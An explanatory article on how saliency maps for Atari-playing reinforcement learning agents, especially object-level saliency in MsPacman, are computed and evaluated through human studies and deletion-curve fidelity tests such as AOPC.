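# Evaluating saliency maps for reinforcement learning agents without human judgement

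## What is a saliency map of a game-playing agent, and why score it without people?

A saliency map is an image that scores each part of a neural network's input, where the score is meant to reflect how much that part affected the network's output. Researchers in computer vision developed these maps for image classifiers, programs that name what a photograph contains. Others then applied them to agents, programs that learn to play video games by trying actions and collecting rewards. The scores are easy to read as a heat map laid over the game screen, but they are hard to check because there is no independent record of why the network chose one move over another.

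Researchers can check a saliency map by showing it to people or by experimenting on the network. In the experiments, they hide the regions that the map ranks highest, scramble the network's weights, or let the agent play on with part of the screen missing, and record what happens. Most of these experiments date from 2018 to 2022 and use Atari games.

### An agent that plays MsPacman

In MsPacman, a game for the Atari 2600 console, the player steers a figure through a maze, eating pellets and the occasional cherry for points while avoiding ghosts. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih et al., 2013) introduced the standard agent for such games, the deep Q-network (DQN). Preprocessing reduces each of the console's 210 by 160 pixel frames to an 84 by 84 pixel grey image. The network receives the four latest images as a stack of 28,224 numbers, called the *state*. A single frame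 does not show which way a ghost is moving. Several frames together give an approximate velocity, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains.

An *action* is one joystick position. The software that runs the games for the agent has 18 of them, according to the Farama Foundation's *Environments* page, and MsPacman uses nine, by the count in Packt's *Creating a Pacman game in OpenAI Gym*. After each action the game returns a reward, which is the change in the score. The *policy* is the rule that assigns an action to every state. A good policy maximises the discounted sum of rewards to come,

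R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant points count for less than near ones.

Two quantities follow from this sum. The *Q-value* Q(s, a) is the sum the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. The *state value* V(s) is the sum it can expect from s when the policy picks the first action too. A DQN estimates the Q-values and has one output for each action, so a single pass through the network yields all nine. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, gives the rule from which such an agent learns:

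Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, and α is the step size. After every move, the estimate shifts a little towards the reward just received plus the highest estimate for the next state.

The trained agent takes the action with the highest Q-value, which is also the state value under that policy. Suppose the network outputs 50 for left, 49 for down and 48 for every other action (invented numbers). The agent goes left, but it would expect nearly as much from any other action, because the situation as a whole is promising. The parts of the screen that explain the 50 may therefore differ from the parts that explain why the agent prefers left.

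### What a map asserts

Anyone who publishes a saliency map for this agent claims that some parts of the screen affected the Q-value for left more than others. Several families of methods produce the saliency scores. Gradient methods compute how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in each pixel. Propagation methods start from the output and pass relevance back through the network, layer by layer, using special rules. Perturbation methods blur, black out or otherwise alter a region and measure how much the output changes. Object-level saliency, which Li, Sycara and Iyer introduced in 2017, removes one whole object at a time, such as a ghost or a pellet, and scores it by the change in the output.

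Few saliency methods for agents work at the level of objects. Saulières counts 32 works that explain agents with saliency maps. The largest group, 15 works, uses attention mechanisms, modules that make the network weight some regions of the image more than others. Ten perturb the input, and only three of those treat whole objects as the unit.

Describing how good a map is requires three terms. The first is *relevance*, which is how much a part of the input affects the agent's output. It can be measured by changing that part and recording how much the output changes. If painting the cherry black lowers the Q-value for left from 50 to 44, the cherry has a relevance of 6. Blurring the cherry or measuring a different output might give a different number, so a relevance score applies only to one kind of change and one chosen output.

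*Fidelity* is how well the map's ranking of the parts matches their measured relevance. Suppose blacking out a ghost lowers the Q-value by 15 points and blacking out the cherry lowers it by 6. A map that ranks the cherry above the ghost has the order wrong. *Robustness* is how little the map changes when the input changes slightly and the agent's decision stays the same. Robustness cannot replace fidelity, because a method that returned the same map for every frame would be perfectly robust but useless.

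Many papers use "fidelity" and "faithfulness" as synonyms. *EvalAttAI* (2023), a paper on image classifiers, uses "faithfulness" for whether the highlighted pixels really matter to the model and "fidelity metrics" for attempts to measure this. It reports no consensus on which metric is best.

### Why looking at a map is a weak test

In an early paper on object-level saliency, *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018) printed a pixel map and an object map of the same MsPacman frame and judged "by visual inspection" that the object map gave better transparency. The object map is easier to read because it shows separate shapes in shades of grey where the pixel map shows a vague region. But their judgement is no evidence of which map ranks the parts of the screen correctly.

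Judging saliency maps by eye works a little better for photographs than for game frames. Sundar (2018), in *Transparency in Deep Reinforcement Learning Networks*, a master's thesis from the same group, applied four methods to a photograph of a horse and then to a frame of MsPacman. A viewer knows roughly where the bright area should be on the horse photograph, but has no such expectation for the game frame. It contains the player's figure, ghosts, rows of pellets, perhaps a cherry, the score and the spare lives, and almost any of them could plausibly explain a move. On the game frame the four methods produced what Sundar calls "vastly different" results, which suggested quite different reasons for the same action. Some of the disagreement may not mean that any method is wrong, because a gradient and a deletion measure different things, but a viewer can't tell how much from the maps alone.

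Even the horse example shows only that the map agrees with the viewer. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a paper about language software, Jacovi and Goldberg call an explanation *plausible* if it convinces people and *faithful* if it reflects how the model reached its output. An explanation can be either one without the other. Their example is a text generator that learns from explanations written by humans. Its output will sound right, but there is no guarantee that it describes the model. Similarly, a program could highlight the nearest ghost in every frame of MsPacman, and many viewers would find its maps sensible even though it never consulted the agent's network.

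Huber, Limmer and André (2022), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, write that people usually adjust the parameters of a saliency method by hand until the maps look reasonable. They warn that this can produce convincing maps that do not match the agent's reasoning. Appearance is an especially poor guide when the agent plays badly, as their DQN did at MsPacman, because a faithful map of a weak player should sometimes look odd.

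Judging a saliency map by eye also leaves a lot of room for interpretation. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) reviewed how researchers had used saliency maps of agents and found that their explanations were often unfalsifiable and could be highly subjective. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (Maier, Bayer and Krauss, 2026) still describes a field in which a map can look plausible and confident but be wrong, and no one can tell because the network's true workings are unknown.

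### The 2018 pilot study

Human evaluation works better when people are given a task with a right answer. Iyer and colleagues did this with 40 participants from the University of Pittsburgh, who watched MsPacman clips on a projector and wrote their answers on paper.

In the matching task, participants watched a five-second clip twice, then saw three frames of an object saliency map and had to say whether they came from that clip. Half of the 20 test trials were true matches. In the others, the maps came from a different clip, in which the player's figure was in the same area of the maze but moved differently. Participants were right 61.0% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Their accuracy rose from 56.5% in the first half of the trials to 65.5% in the second.

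In the harder prediction task, a clip stopped just before a crucial move, and the participants had to predict the move. Half of them then saw the last three frames as ordinary screenshots, and the other half saw them as object saliency maps. The map group got 58.0% right and the screenshot group 56.5%, which is not a significant difference.

The average combines very different results from the ten test scenes. The screenshot group predicted the agent's move better in one scene, and the map group did better in two. In one of the scenes where the map group did better, the figure was heading down and could turn left towards a cherry or continue towards some pellets. In the screenshot group, 75% predicted that it would turn towards the cherry, as a human player might. In the map group, 60% correctly predicted that it would continue down, where the map showed dark, influential pellets. Although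 it comes from only one scene out of ten, this is the study's most encouraging result, because the map moved people's predictions away from their own idea of good play and towards the agent's.

The matching task measures whether people can connect a map with a stretch of play. This is a weak test of the shading, because an object map also shows where the objects are. A participant could match ghosts and pellets by position and score well even if every shade of grey were wrong. The prediction task comes closer to testing the map, since predictions can be checked against the agent's actual move. But a wrong prediction may come from a bad map or from a reader who misunderstood a good one, and the percentages don't show which. Iyer and colleagues suspected that too little training had held the map group back. That group also couldn't see the walls or identify the objects in the final frames,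 so the experiment compared maps with screenshots and didn't test whether adding maps to screenshots helps.

No group saw pixel maps, so the study cannot show that object-level saliency is better than other methods, even at helping readers. It is also somewhat unclear which agent the participants watched. Iyer and colleagues name a DQN variant that receives object positions as extra input, while Sundar, who reports the same figures, calls the agent a trained DQN. No later study appears to have repeated the experiment.

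### The case for computational tests, and its limit

Huber and colleagues argue for automatic tests because researchers had until then evaluated agents' saliency maps mostly with user studies, which on their own may measure only how convincing the maps look. For example, a human study in *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2024) asked participants to answer yes or no on whether a map was reasonable and agreed with their own understanding. Their answers measure plausibility almost by definition, though the paper also ran automatic tests. Huber and colleagues point out that comparing maps with the chess pieces experts consider important has a similar weakness, because it checks the map against human reasoning.

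A computational test takes its measurements from the network and takes little effort to repeat. Huber and colleagues tested each method on 1,000 states from each of four games, more than a panel of volunteers could assess. They recommend such tests as preliminary evidence before recruiting participants. Sundar's thesis had included a small computational comparison of the fidelity of different saliency methods for deep reinforcement learning agents, including object-level saliency, four years before Huber and colleagues published what they believed was the first.

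User studies and comparisons with other methods are both uncommon in work on explaining agents. Of the 238 works Saulières examined, 55 included a user study and 55 included a comparison with another method's explanations.

A saliency map that gets a good automatic score may be faithful to the agent but still useless to the person reading it. Huber and colleagues concede that saliency maps alone may not be a suitable final explanation for end-users. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) had earlier reported a study with 124 participants and an agent in a simple strategy game. Participants understood the agent significantly better than a control group only when they saw saliency maps together with bars that broke down the agent's expected rewards by type.

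Studies of image classifiers have found similar results. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) found that automatic scores for maps correlated poorly with how well people performed when working with the classifier. On the hard task of telling dog breeds apart, the maps made the human-AI team perform worse than the AI alone. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) tested three common fidelity measures and found that all of them predicted practical usefulness poorly. Nobody seems to have run the equivalent comparison for game-playing agents, so we can only guess how far these results apply to them.

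Developers often feed saliency maps into larger explanation systems, where users may never see the maps. Huber and colleagues argue that checking fidelity matters even more in these systems. An error in the map would pass into the final explanation, and users could not spot it by looking at the map.

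## How do object-level saliency and its rivals compute their scores?

Object-level saliency and some of its rivals hide part of the input, but they differ in what they hide, what they replace it with and what they calculate from the network's outputs. Other rivals use the network's gradients. Two methods can therefore give the same ghost very different scores, even when both run correctly.

### Finding an object and removing it

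Object saliency began as a by-product. Li, Sycara and Iyer (2017), in *Object-sensitive Deep Reinforcement Learning*, mainly wanted agents that play better. They gave the network extra input channels, one for each type of object, which hold a 1 wherever an object of that type covers a pixel and a 0 everywhere else. This required a program that finds objects, and the same program made it possible to explain the agent's moves object by object. The procedure is short:

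1. Find every object in the frame.
2. Paint one of them in the background colour.
3. Run the network on the altered state and read off the Q-value of the action the agent chose.
4. Subtract this from the Q-value in the original state, then restore the object and go on to the next.

The score of an object o is therefore

w = Q(s, a) − Q(sₒ, a)

where a is the agent's chosen action and sₒ is the state without the object. Li and colleagues call an object with a positive score "good", because its presence adds to the reward the agent expects. An object with a negative score is "bad".

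Object-level saliency finds objects by template matching. The researcher makes a small picture of each type of object by hand, and a program slides it across the frame, calculating how closely the pixels agree at each position. Li and colleagues checked this on 100 hand-labelled frames from each of five games. Everything the program reported was a real object, but it missed some, finding 88% of the labelled objects in Riverraid, 92% in MsPacman and 96% in Freeway and BankHeist.

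A state holds four frames, and Li and colleagues do not specify whether they erase the object from all of them. If they erased a ghost only from the newest frame, the network would still receive it in the other three, and the score would partly measure the effect of a ghost suddenly vanishing.

Li and colleagues first used the maps to compare two agents, one with the extra object channels and one without. The agents chose the same action in 98% of 1,000 states, and Li and colleagues looked at maps for some of the rest. In one state the player's figure stood just to the right of a ghost. The agent with object channels went right. The agent without them went left, towards the ghost, and its map emphasised a pellet on that side and not the ghost. Li and colleagues concluded that this agent had not noticed the ghost. This is plausible, but they didn't test it, for example by moving the ghost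 and checking whether the agent's choice changed.

In 2018, Iyer and colleagues kept the formula and the template matching and added the human study. Later that year, Sundar replaced the object finder and gave a reason for treating objects as the unit. The argument is based on adversarial noise, a pattern that changes a network's output but is too faint for people to see. Sundar generated this noise for frames of Freeway and Space Invaders under tighter and tighter limits, and found that eventually it altered only pixels belonging to objects. This suggests that the agents' decisions depended mostly on objects, though the evidence is a few frames from two games. The result is also puzzling, because the formula Sundar gives for the noise moves every pixel with a non-zero gradient by the same amount, so tightening the limit should make the noise fainter everywhere, not confine it to objects.

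Sundar's finder uses graph-based segmentation, which groups similar pixels and needs no templates. Every pixel starts as its own component, with links to its eight neighbours. The weight of a link is the difference in intensity between the two pixels. The algorithm merges two components if the link between them weighs less than a threshold, which it calculates for each component C as

Int(C) + k/|C|

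and it uses the smaller of the two thresholds. Int(C) is the heaviest link in the lightest set of links that holds the component together, and |C| is its number of pixels. The second term lets small components grow easily. With Sundar's k of 300, a component of 10 pixels gets an extra allowance of 30, while a component of 100 pixels gets only 3. A slight Gaussian blur (σ = 0.2) smooths the frame beforehand, and a final step merges any component smaller than 5 pixels into a larger one.

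Segmentation works on games without templates, but a segment is only a group of similar pixels, so it could merge two touching objects of the same colour or split an object with several colours. A four-pixel bullet would merge into its surroundings and never get a score.

Sundar describes two ways of removing an object. The first, inpainting, works inwards from the object's edge, replacing each pixel with a weighted average of the known pixels around it. The second fills the object's area with the background colour. On a plain background, the two should give nearly the same picture. Next to a wall, however, inpainting could smear the wall's colour into the gap, and the Q-value would then reflect the smear as well as the missing object.

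### Reading the sign

Sundar also reversed the subtraction:

w = Q(sₒ, a) − Q(s, a)

Suppose Q(s, left) is 10. It falls to 8 without one pellet and rises to 11.5 without one ghost. The 2017 formula gives the pellet 10 − 8 = +2 and the ghost 10 − 11.5 = −1.5. The thesis formula gives −2 and +1.5. Both results mean that the pellet adds 2 points to what the agent expects from going left and the ghost takes away 1.5. Anyone who compares numbers from the two publications has to reverse the signs in one set.

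The reversal may come from how the maps look. In Sundar's maps, darker objects support the agent's action, which fits a formula that gives supporting objects the lowest scores. Participants in the 2018 human study also treated dark pellets as attractive, although that paper's formula gives supporting objects positive scores.

The ghost's score of −1.5 is not necessarily a reason against going left, though it is easy to misread as one. If removing the ghost raises the Q-value of every action by 1.5, the ghost makes the situation worse but doesn't affect the agent's choice.

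The sign also affects the ranking. If removing a cherry lowers the Q-value by 0.5, the order from most to least supportive is pellet, cherry, ghost, but the order by size of effect is pellet, ghost, cherry. Anyone running a test that removes the highest-ranked objects first has to choose which order to use.

### Methods that use gradients

The simplest rival is the input gradient, which Li and colleagues call pixel saliency:

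w = ∂Q(s, a)/∂s

Gradient saliency is the slope of the Q-value with respect to each pixel, taken at the current state. Close to that state, the Q-value behaves like a weighted sum of the pixels, with the slopes as weights. One backward pass through the network computes all the slopes. But a slope describes the effect of a tiny change in a pixel's brightness, so it may not predict the effect of a large change such as deleting a ghost. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) also note in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* that changing a frame in the direction of the gradient tends to produce an image unlike any real frame of the game.

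Guided backpropagation alters the backward pass. The network contains many ReLUs, units that pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. An ordinary gradient stops at a ReLU that was off. Guided backpropagation also stops it wherever the gradient itself is negative:

g_new = g if h > 0 and g > 0, otherwise 0

Here h is the unit's input and g is the gradient arriving from the output side. This filters out paths through which the input lowers the Q-value, which often makes the map cleaner, but the result is no longer the gradient of any function the network computes.

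Grad-CAM works on the network's last convolutional layer, a set of small grids that record where in the frame the network detects certain patterns. It first gives each grid Aₖ a weight, the average slope of the Q-value over the grid's Z cells, and then adds up the weighted grids:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂Q(s, a)/∂Aₖ(i, j)

map = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAₖ)

The final ReLU discards all evidence against the action. The map is only as fine as the grids, so several neighbouring pellets may share one cell. Sundar doubts that Grad-CAM suits these agents at all, because they learn to estimate rewards rather than classify images, and because very different screens can lead to the same joystick position.

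The optimised mask combines gradients with deletion. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, search for the smallest region whose removal makes a classifier's score drop sharply. Their mask m gives each pixel a value between 1 (keep) and 0 (delete). In Sundar's version for agents, the search minimises

λ₁‖1 − m‖₁ + λ₂ Σᵤ‖∇m(u)‖ᵝ + Q(s_m, a)

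where s_m is the state after the mask has taken effect. The first term is the cost of deleting pixels, the second is a penalty for ragged masks, and the third is the Q-value that remains. The full version also averages the Q-value over small shifts of the image and enlarges the mask from a coarse one, because an unrestricted search tends to find odd patterns that fool the network.

This search takes hundreds of forward and backward passes per map, according to *Techniques for Interpretable Machine Learning* (2018). But it looks directly for a compact region that matters, and it was the rival closest to object saliency in the early steps of Sundar's deletion test. However, it looks only for regions that support the action. Deleting the ghost in the example would raise both the Q-value and the mask penalty, so the search does not delete it and the map shows nothing there.

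Replacing a probability with a Q-value may also change the balance between the terms. A probability never exceeds 1, whereas Huber and colleagues saw Q-values of around 1 in some MsPacman states and around 50 in others. With the same λ₁, the search would probably delete much more of the screen in the states with higher Q-values. A later variant for image classifiers, extremal perturbations, avoids this problem by fixing the size of the mask in advance, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains.

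### Methods that hide patches, spots or random areas

Occlusion is the closest to object saliency in its arithmetic. It covers a square patch with a single colour, runs the network again and gives every pixel in the patch the score

S = Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a)

where s′ is the state with the patch covered. If a patch covers the pellet and nothing else, it gets the same +2 as the pellet does in the 2017 formula. If it covers half the pellet and part of a ghost, its score mixes the two. Occlusion needs no object finder, but someone has to choose the size of the patch and the colour.

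Greydanus and colleagues avoid solid colours because a covering patch adds edges and colours of its own. They mention that a grey square might make an image classifier more confident that it sees an elephant. Their method blurs a small round spot:

I′ = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A ⊙ M

I is the frame, A is a blurred copy of it, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The weights M are close to 1 at the centre of the spot and decrease with distance. If the ball in Pong is in the spot, the blur spreads its pixels out and makes its position less certain.

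Their agents have two outputs, a preference for each action and an estimate of the state value, so the method produces two maps:

S_π = ½‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²

S_V = ½(V(I) − V(I′))²

Here π stands for the network's raw preferences before it converts them into probabilities. Squaring removes the sign, so a pellet and a ghost with effects of equal size get the same score.

For DQNs, which have no separate preferences, Huber and colleagues put the list of all Q-values in place of π, so the score includes actions the agent did not take. Suppose the agent has nine actions, and blurring the pellet lowers the Q-value for left by 2 and changes nothing else. The pellet's score is then ½ × 2² = 2. If blurring the ghost raises all nine Q-values by 1.5, the ghost's score is ½ × 9 × 1.5² ≈ 10.1. This is about five times the pellet's score, even though blurring the ghost doesn't change which action is best.

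Single patches and spots show the effect of hiding one area while everything else stays visible. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, instead hide many random areas at once. They draw a coarse grid in which each cell is visible with probability p, enlarge it to the size of the image with soft edges, shift it at random and multiply it with the image, which darkens the hidden parts. After N such masks, the score of pixel λ is

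S(λ) = (1/pN) Σᵢ Q(s ⊙ Mᵢ, a) · Mᵢ(λ)

*Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out that, apart from the soft edges, this is the network's average output over the masks that leave the pixel visible. The coarse grid keeps the number of possible masks manageable and avoids speckled images, which can change the output for reasons unrelated to the picture's content.

When the output is a Q-value, a pixel's RISE score shows whether the pixel raises or lowers that value only when compared with the score of a pixel that has no effect. In the pellet and ghost example, if the two effects add up, Q(s, left) is 9.5 without either object. If each is visible half the time, the average Q-value is 10.75 when the pellet is visible and 9 when the ghost is visible. A pixel with no effect gets the overall average, 9.75. The pellet is 1 above this baseline and the ghost is 0.75 below it, which is exactly half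 of their object scores in the 2017 formula.

LIME also hides random combinations, but it first divides the frame into superpixels, groups of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. It blacks out different combinations of them and records the Q-value each time. Then it fits a simple model to the results, usually a linear one:

Q ≈ w₀ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …

Each z is 1 if its superpixel is visible and 0 if hidden. The fit gives more weight to samples that resemble the original frame. The coefficient wⱼ is the score of superpixel j. In the additive example, a superpixel that exactly covers the pellet would get +2, and one that exactly covers the ghost would get −1.5.

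The benchmark by Huber and colleagues did not include object saliency. The closest method it tested was LIME with the segmentation algorithm used in Sundar's thesis, one of three algorithms they used with LIME. Both methods can start from the same regions, but object saliency removes them one at a time, while LIME removes them in combinations. Petsiuk and colleagues object that superpixels may not match the regions the network relies on, and the same objection applies to Sundar's segments.

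### SARFA, and the choice of what to subtract

In *Explain Your Move*, Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019) criticise the object score itself. In their chess example, White makes a bishop move that traps Black's rook and queen. The white queen plays no part in the trap, but removing it greatly changes the move's Q-value, because White would be worse off whatever the next move. The object score therefore marks the white queen as important. Removing a black pawn improves another bishop move without changing the value of the chosen one. The score of Greydanus and colleagues marks the pawn as important because it counts changes in every action.

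Their method, SARFA, tries to exclude both. It starts with a softmax, which turns the Q-values into shares that add up to 1:

P(s, a) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ_b exp Q(s, b)

The first ingredient is Δp = P(s, a) − P(s′, a), the fall in the chosen action's share after the perturbation. If every Q-value changes by the same amount, the shares stay the same and Δp is zero. The second ingredient measures how much the other actions change relative to one another. SARFA applies the softmax to the other actions alone, before and after the perturbation, and calculates the Kullback–Leibler divergence D between the results, which is zero if they are identical and grows as they differ. It then combines the two:

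K = 1/(1 + D)

S = 2KΔp/(K + Δp)

This is the harmonic mean of K and Δp, which is low if either of them is low.

Suppose the agent has only three actions, with Q-values of 10 for left, 9 for down and 8 for up. The share of left is 0.67. Removing the pellet lowers the value of left to 8 and leaves the others unchanged, so the share falls to 0.21. Δp is 0.45 and K is 1, which gives the pellet a score of 0.62. Removing the ghost raises all three Q-values by 1.5, so the ghost's score is zero. Its object score of −1.5 correctly describes its effect on the reward the agent expects, but doesn't explain why the agent prefers left.

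The softmax makes SARFA sensitive to the scale of the rewards. If every Q-value were ten times smaller, the agent would play identically, but the pellet's Δp would shrink from 0.45 to about 0.05. SARFA is also poorly suited to scoring features that count against the chosen action. Puri and colleagues define the score as between 0 and 1, but their formula produces a negative number when the perturbation increases the chosen action's share. Anyone who implements it has to decide how to handle that case.

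In chess, SARFA removes whole pieces, so it is an object-level method there. On Atari games, Puri and colleagues instead blurred spots of the image, as Greydanus and colleagues had done. SARFA's formula doesn't depend on what is removed or blurred, so it could also be applied to game objects such as ghosts and pellets.

The chess experiments are a rare case in which the unit stays the same and only the formula changes. Puri and colleagues gave 40 players 15 puzzles. The players solved 57% without a map, 72% with SARFA maps and 25% with maps from the object score. In the text, Puri and colleagues describe the object-score maps as marginally better than no map, which contradicts these percentages. The percentages measure the maps' usefulness to people, not their fidelity.

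### Unit, access, sign and cost

The table compares the methods as they apply to a Q-value. The compute listed is for a single map and excludes the one run on the original state that most of the methods also need.

| Method | Unit scored | Needs the network's internals | Sign | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object saliency | Whole object | No | Yes | One run per object |
| Input gradient | Pixel | Yes | Yes | One backward pass |
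| Guided backpropagation | Pixel | Yes | Yes, after filtering out negative paths | One backward pass |
| Grad-CAM | Cell of the last convolutional layer | Yes | Support only | One backward pass |
| Optimised mask | Region found by the search | Yes | Support only | Hundreds of forward and backward passes |
| Occlusion | Square patch | No | Yes | One run per patch |
| Blur-based score | Blurred spot | No | No | One run per spot |
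| RISE | Pixel, through random masks | No | Only relative to the average | One run per mask |
| LIME | Superpixel | No | Yes | One run per sample, plus the fit |
| SARFA | Piece, patch or spot | No | Support only | One run per perturbation |

Methods that don't need access to an agent's internals work on any agent that accepts altered frames and reveals its outputs. Object saliency is one of these methods, but its formula uses a Q-value. The formula would need a different quantity for an agent like those of Greydanus and colleagues, which outputs preferences and a state value.

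Li and colleagues say object saliency takes 2k runs of the network for k objects, but k + 1 are enough because the original state is the same each time. A MsPacman maze full of pellets therefore takes longer than one the agent has nearly cleared, though even 150 objects would need only 151 runs. The blur-based score uses 256 spots when it samples every fifth pixel in each direction of an 80 by 80 frame. Occlusion with non-overlapping patches of 4 by 4 pixels needs 441 patches on an 84 by 84 frame, and Huber and colleagues tried RISE with 500 to 3,000 masks. These counts don't include the time it takes to find the objects, and making templates by hand may take far longer than running the network.

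### What object saliency cannot score

Object saliency gives no score to anything the finder misses. Li and colleagues' finder missed 8% of the labelled objects in MsPacman. On the map, a missed ghost looks the same as a ghost that has no effect on the agent. If the finder detects an object in one frame and misses it in the next, the map changes even if the network treated both frames alike.

The background has no score either. An empty corridor may be the reason the agent escapes to the left, but it contains no object to remove. Adding more kinds of object helps only partly. Li and colleagues mention walls among the objects in MsPacman, but painting a wall in the background colour opens a new passage, so the score would measure the effect of a different maze. The methods Huber and colleagues tested often highlighted the game's score display, which an object map can highlight only if the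 object finder treats the digits as an object.

Removing one object at a time also misses the importance of objects that can substitute for each other. Suppose two power pellets, which let the player eat ghosts for a while, lie to the left, and the agent needs only one to be safe. Q(s, left) is 10 with both pellets or either one present, and 4 with neither. Each pellet gets a score of zero, although removing both lowers Q(s, left) by 6. LIME would give each pellet a score of 3 if it sampled the four combinations equally often and weighted them equally, because some of its samples hide both pellets.

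Object saliency could also remove objects in pairs, but the number of pairs grows quickly with the number of objects. A frame with 50 objects needs 50 single removals and another 1,225 to test every pair, and this still leaves groups of three untested.

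## Does object-level saliency find the most relevant regions first?

If a saliency map ranks the parts of a screen correctly, hiding the highest-ranked parts should change the agent's output more than hiding the lowest-ranked ones. Researchers check this with a deletion curve. They hide the parts one by one, from highest-ranked to lowest, without restoring any, and plot the network's output against the number of hidden parts. A good ranking gives a curve that falls steeply at the start.

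In 2018, Sundar used deletion curves to compare object-level saliency with four other methods on MsPacman, and object-level saliency did best. The comparison is small and leaves several details unclear, but it appears to be the only deletion test that includes object-level saliency.

### The area over the curve

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, reduced the deletion curve to a single number, the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). Their paper, which appeared in a journal in 2017, is about image classifiers. Let f(x₀) be the classifier's score for its chosen class on the original image, and f(xₖ) its score after the experimenter has overwritten the k highest-ranked regions. For L regions,

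AOPC = 1/(L + 1) × Σₖ [f(x₀) − f(xₖ)]

where k runs from 0 to L. Samek and colleagues then average the result over all images.

Suppose the output starts at 0.60 and falls to 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25 as three regions are removed in the map's order. The differences from the start are 0, 0.15, 0.30 and 0.35, with a mean of 0.20. A random order might give 0.58, 0.55 and 0.50, with a mean difference of 0.0425. The map's order is better than the random one by 0.1575.

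If two maps pick out the same regions, AOPC gives a higher score to the one that puts the most important regions first. Removing the three regions in reverse order might have taken the output to 0.55, 0.40 and then 0.25. The output still ends at the same value, but the AOPC is only 0.15.

Samek and colleagues overwrote regions of 9 by 9 pixels with random values. They count a region as relevant if destroying its content in arbitrary ways lowers the score, and they didn't want the result to depend on one particular way of removing information. They repeated the process ten times to reduce the effect of chance. The regions lay on a non-overlapping grid, and the first 100 covered 15.7% of the image. The experimenter makes the map only once, on the intact image. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) makes this explicit in its formal version of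 AOPC, where the original ranking determines which regions are removed at every step.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes relevance back through the network, had the highest AOPC on 5,040 images from each of three collections. Gradient maps had the lowest, and on one collection they did worse than a random order. The classifier had been trained on a different collection of photographs, and Samek and colleagues suggest that its gradients were unreliable on unfamiliar images.

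### Sundar's version for MsPacman

A DQN has no class score, so Sundar used the chosen action's softmax share as f, the same quantity as P(s, a) in SARFA. The action is always the one chosen in the original state. The procedure ranks the pixels of a map from most to least important, replaces the 9 by 9 neighbourhood of each in turn, and records f after every step. Sundar averaged over all the frames of one test episode, except the idle moves at its start, rather than over a collection of photographs.

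Because of the softmax, the test measures an action's Q-value relative to the others. In the earlier example with Q-values of 50 for left, 49 for down and 48 for the other seven actions, left has a share of 0.43. If hiding a ghost lowered all nine values by 10, the share would still be 0.43 and the AOPC would not change. An object map would give that ghost a very large score, because the map measures the Q-value itself. The mismatch affects all five methods in the comparison, since Sundar computed every map from the Q-value.

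The softmax also makes the episode average depend mostly on frames in which the agent clearly prefers one action. In such a frame, the chosen action's share may be 0.95, so a deletion can lower it by a large amount. When all nine actions look about equally good, each has a share of about 0.11, so no deletion can lower the chosen action's share by more than that.

Sundar used the same patch size as Samek and colleagues, whose images were much larger. A patch covered 0.157% of each of their photographs but would cover 1.15% of an 84 by 84 game frame, so 14 non-overlapping patches would hide about the same share of the frame as 100 patches hid of a photograph. A patch centred on a pellet could also hide part of a ghost beside it. Sundar doesn't mention placing patches on a grid, so patches centred on neighbouring pixels may overlap, which could favour some kinds of map over others.

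The description omits two other choices. An object map gives every pixel of an object the same score, so the ranking needs a rule for ordering those pixels. The thesis also ranks pixels in "descending order of importance" without saying whether it uses the sign of an object's score or only its size. If it uses only the size, a ghost with a large negative score could rank near the top, and hiding it might raise the output.

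### The result

Object saliency had the highest AOPC, which kept rising as more of the frame was removed. The optimised mask was about as good in the early steps, which Sundar considers the most important. Guided backpropagation scored slightly above the plain gradient, and both were below zero in the middle of the test. Grad-CAM was lowest overall and also fell below zero at some of the later steps.

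AOPC is a running average, so it can rise even when the latest deletion increases the output. In the worked example, it goes from 0.075 after one step to 0.15 after two and 0.20 after three. If a fourth deletion then raised the output from 0.25 to 0.30, the AOPC would still rise, to 0.22. The rising curve for object saliency therefore doesn't show that every further deletion made the agent less certain of its action.

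It is also unclear what "below zero" means. Samek and colleagues plotted each method relative to a random order. Sundar mentions a comparison with a random baseline, but the formula in the thesis does not subtract one. Without that subtraction, a positive score can still be worse than random. For instance, an order that takes the output from 0.60 to 0.58, 0.57 and 0.56 has an AOPC of 0.0225, which is 0.02 below the random order in the example. If Sundar subtracted the baseline, the gradient maps did worse than chance in the middle of the test. If not, hiding the pixels they ranked highest made the agent more certain of its action on average. Subtracting the same baseline from all five curves would not change their order, so object saliency comes first either way. But without the baseline, we can't tell how far ahead of chance it was.

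Sundar suggests that the gradient maps did badly because their explanations are so local, and that Grad-CAM did badly because a DQN learns to predict rewards rather than label images, but tests neither idea. One could test the idea about Grad-CAM by training a network of the same design to label each frame with the agent's action, then checking whether Grad-CAM does better on that network.

### Does the test favour methods that delete things?

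Huber and colleagues left deletion out of *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* because they thought it was too similar to the way perturbation methods make their maps. They used an insertion curve instead, which starts with a completely hidden frame and restores the highest-ranked parts first.

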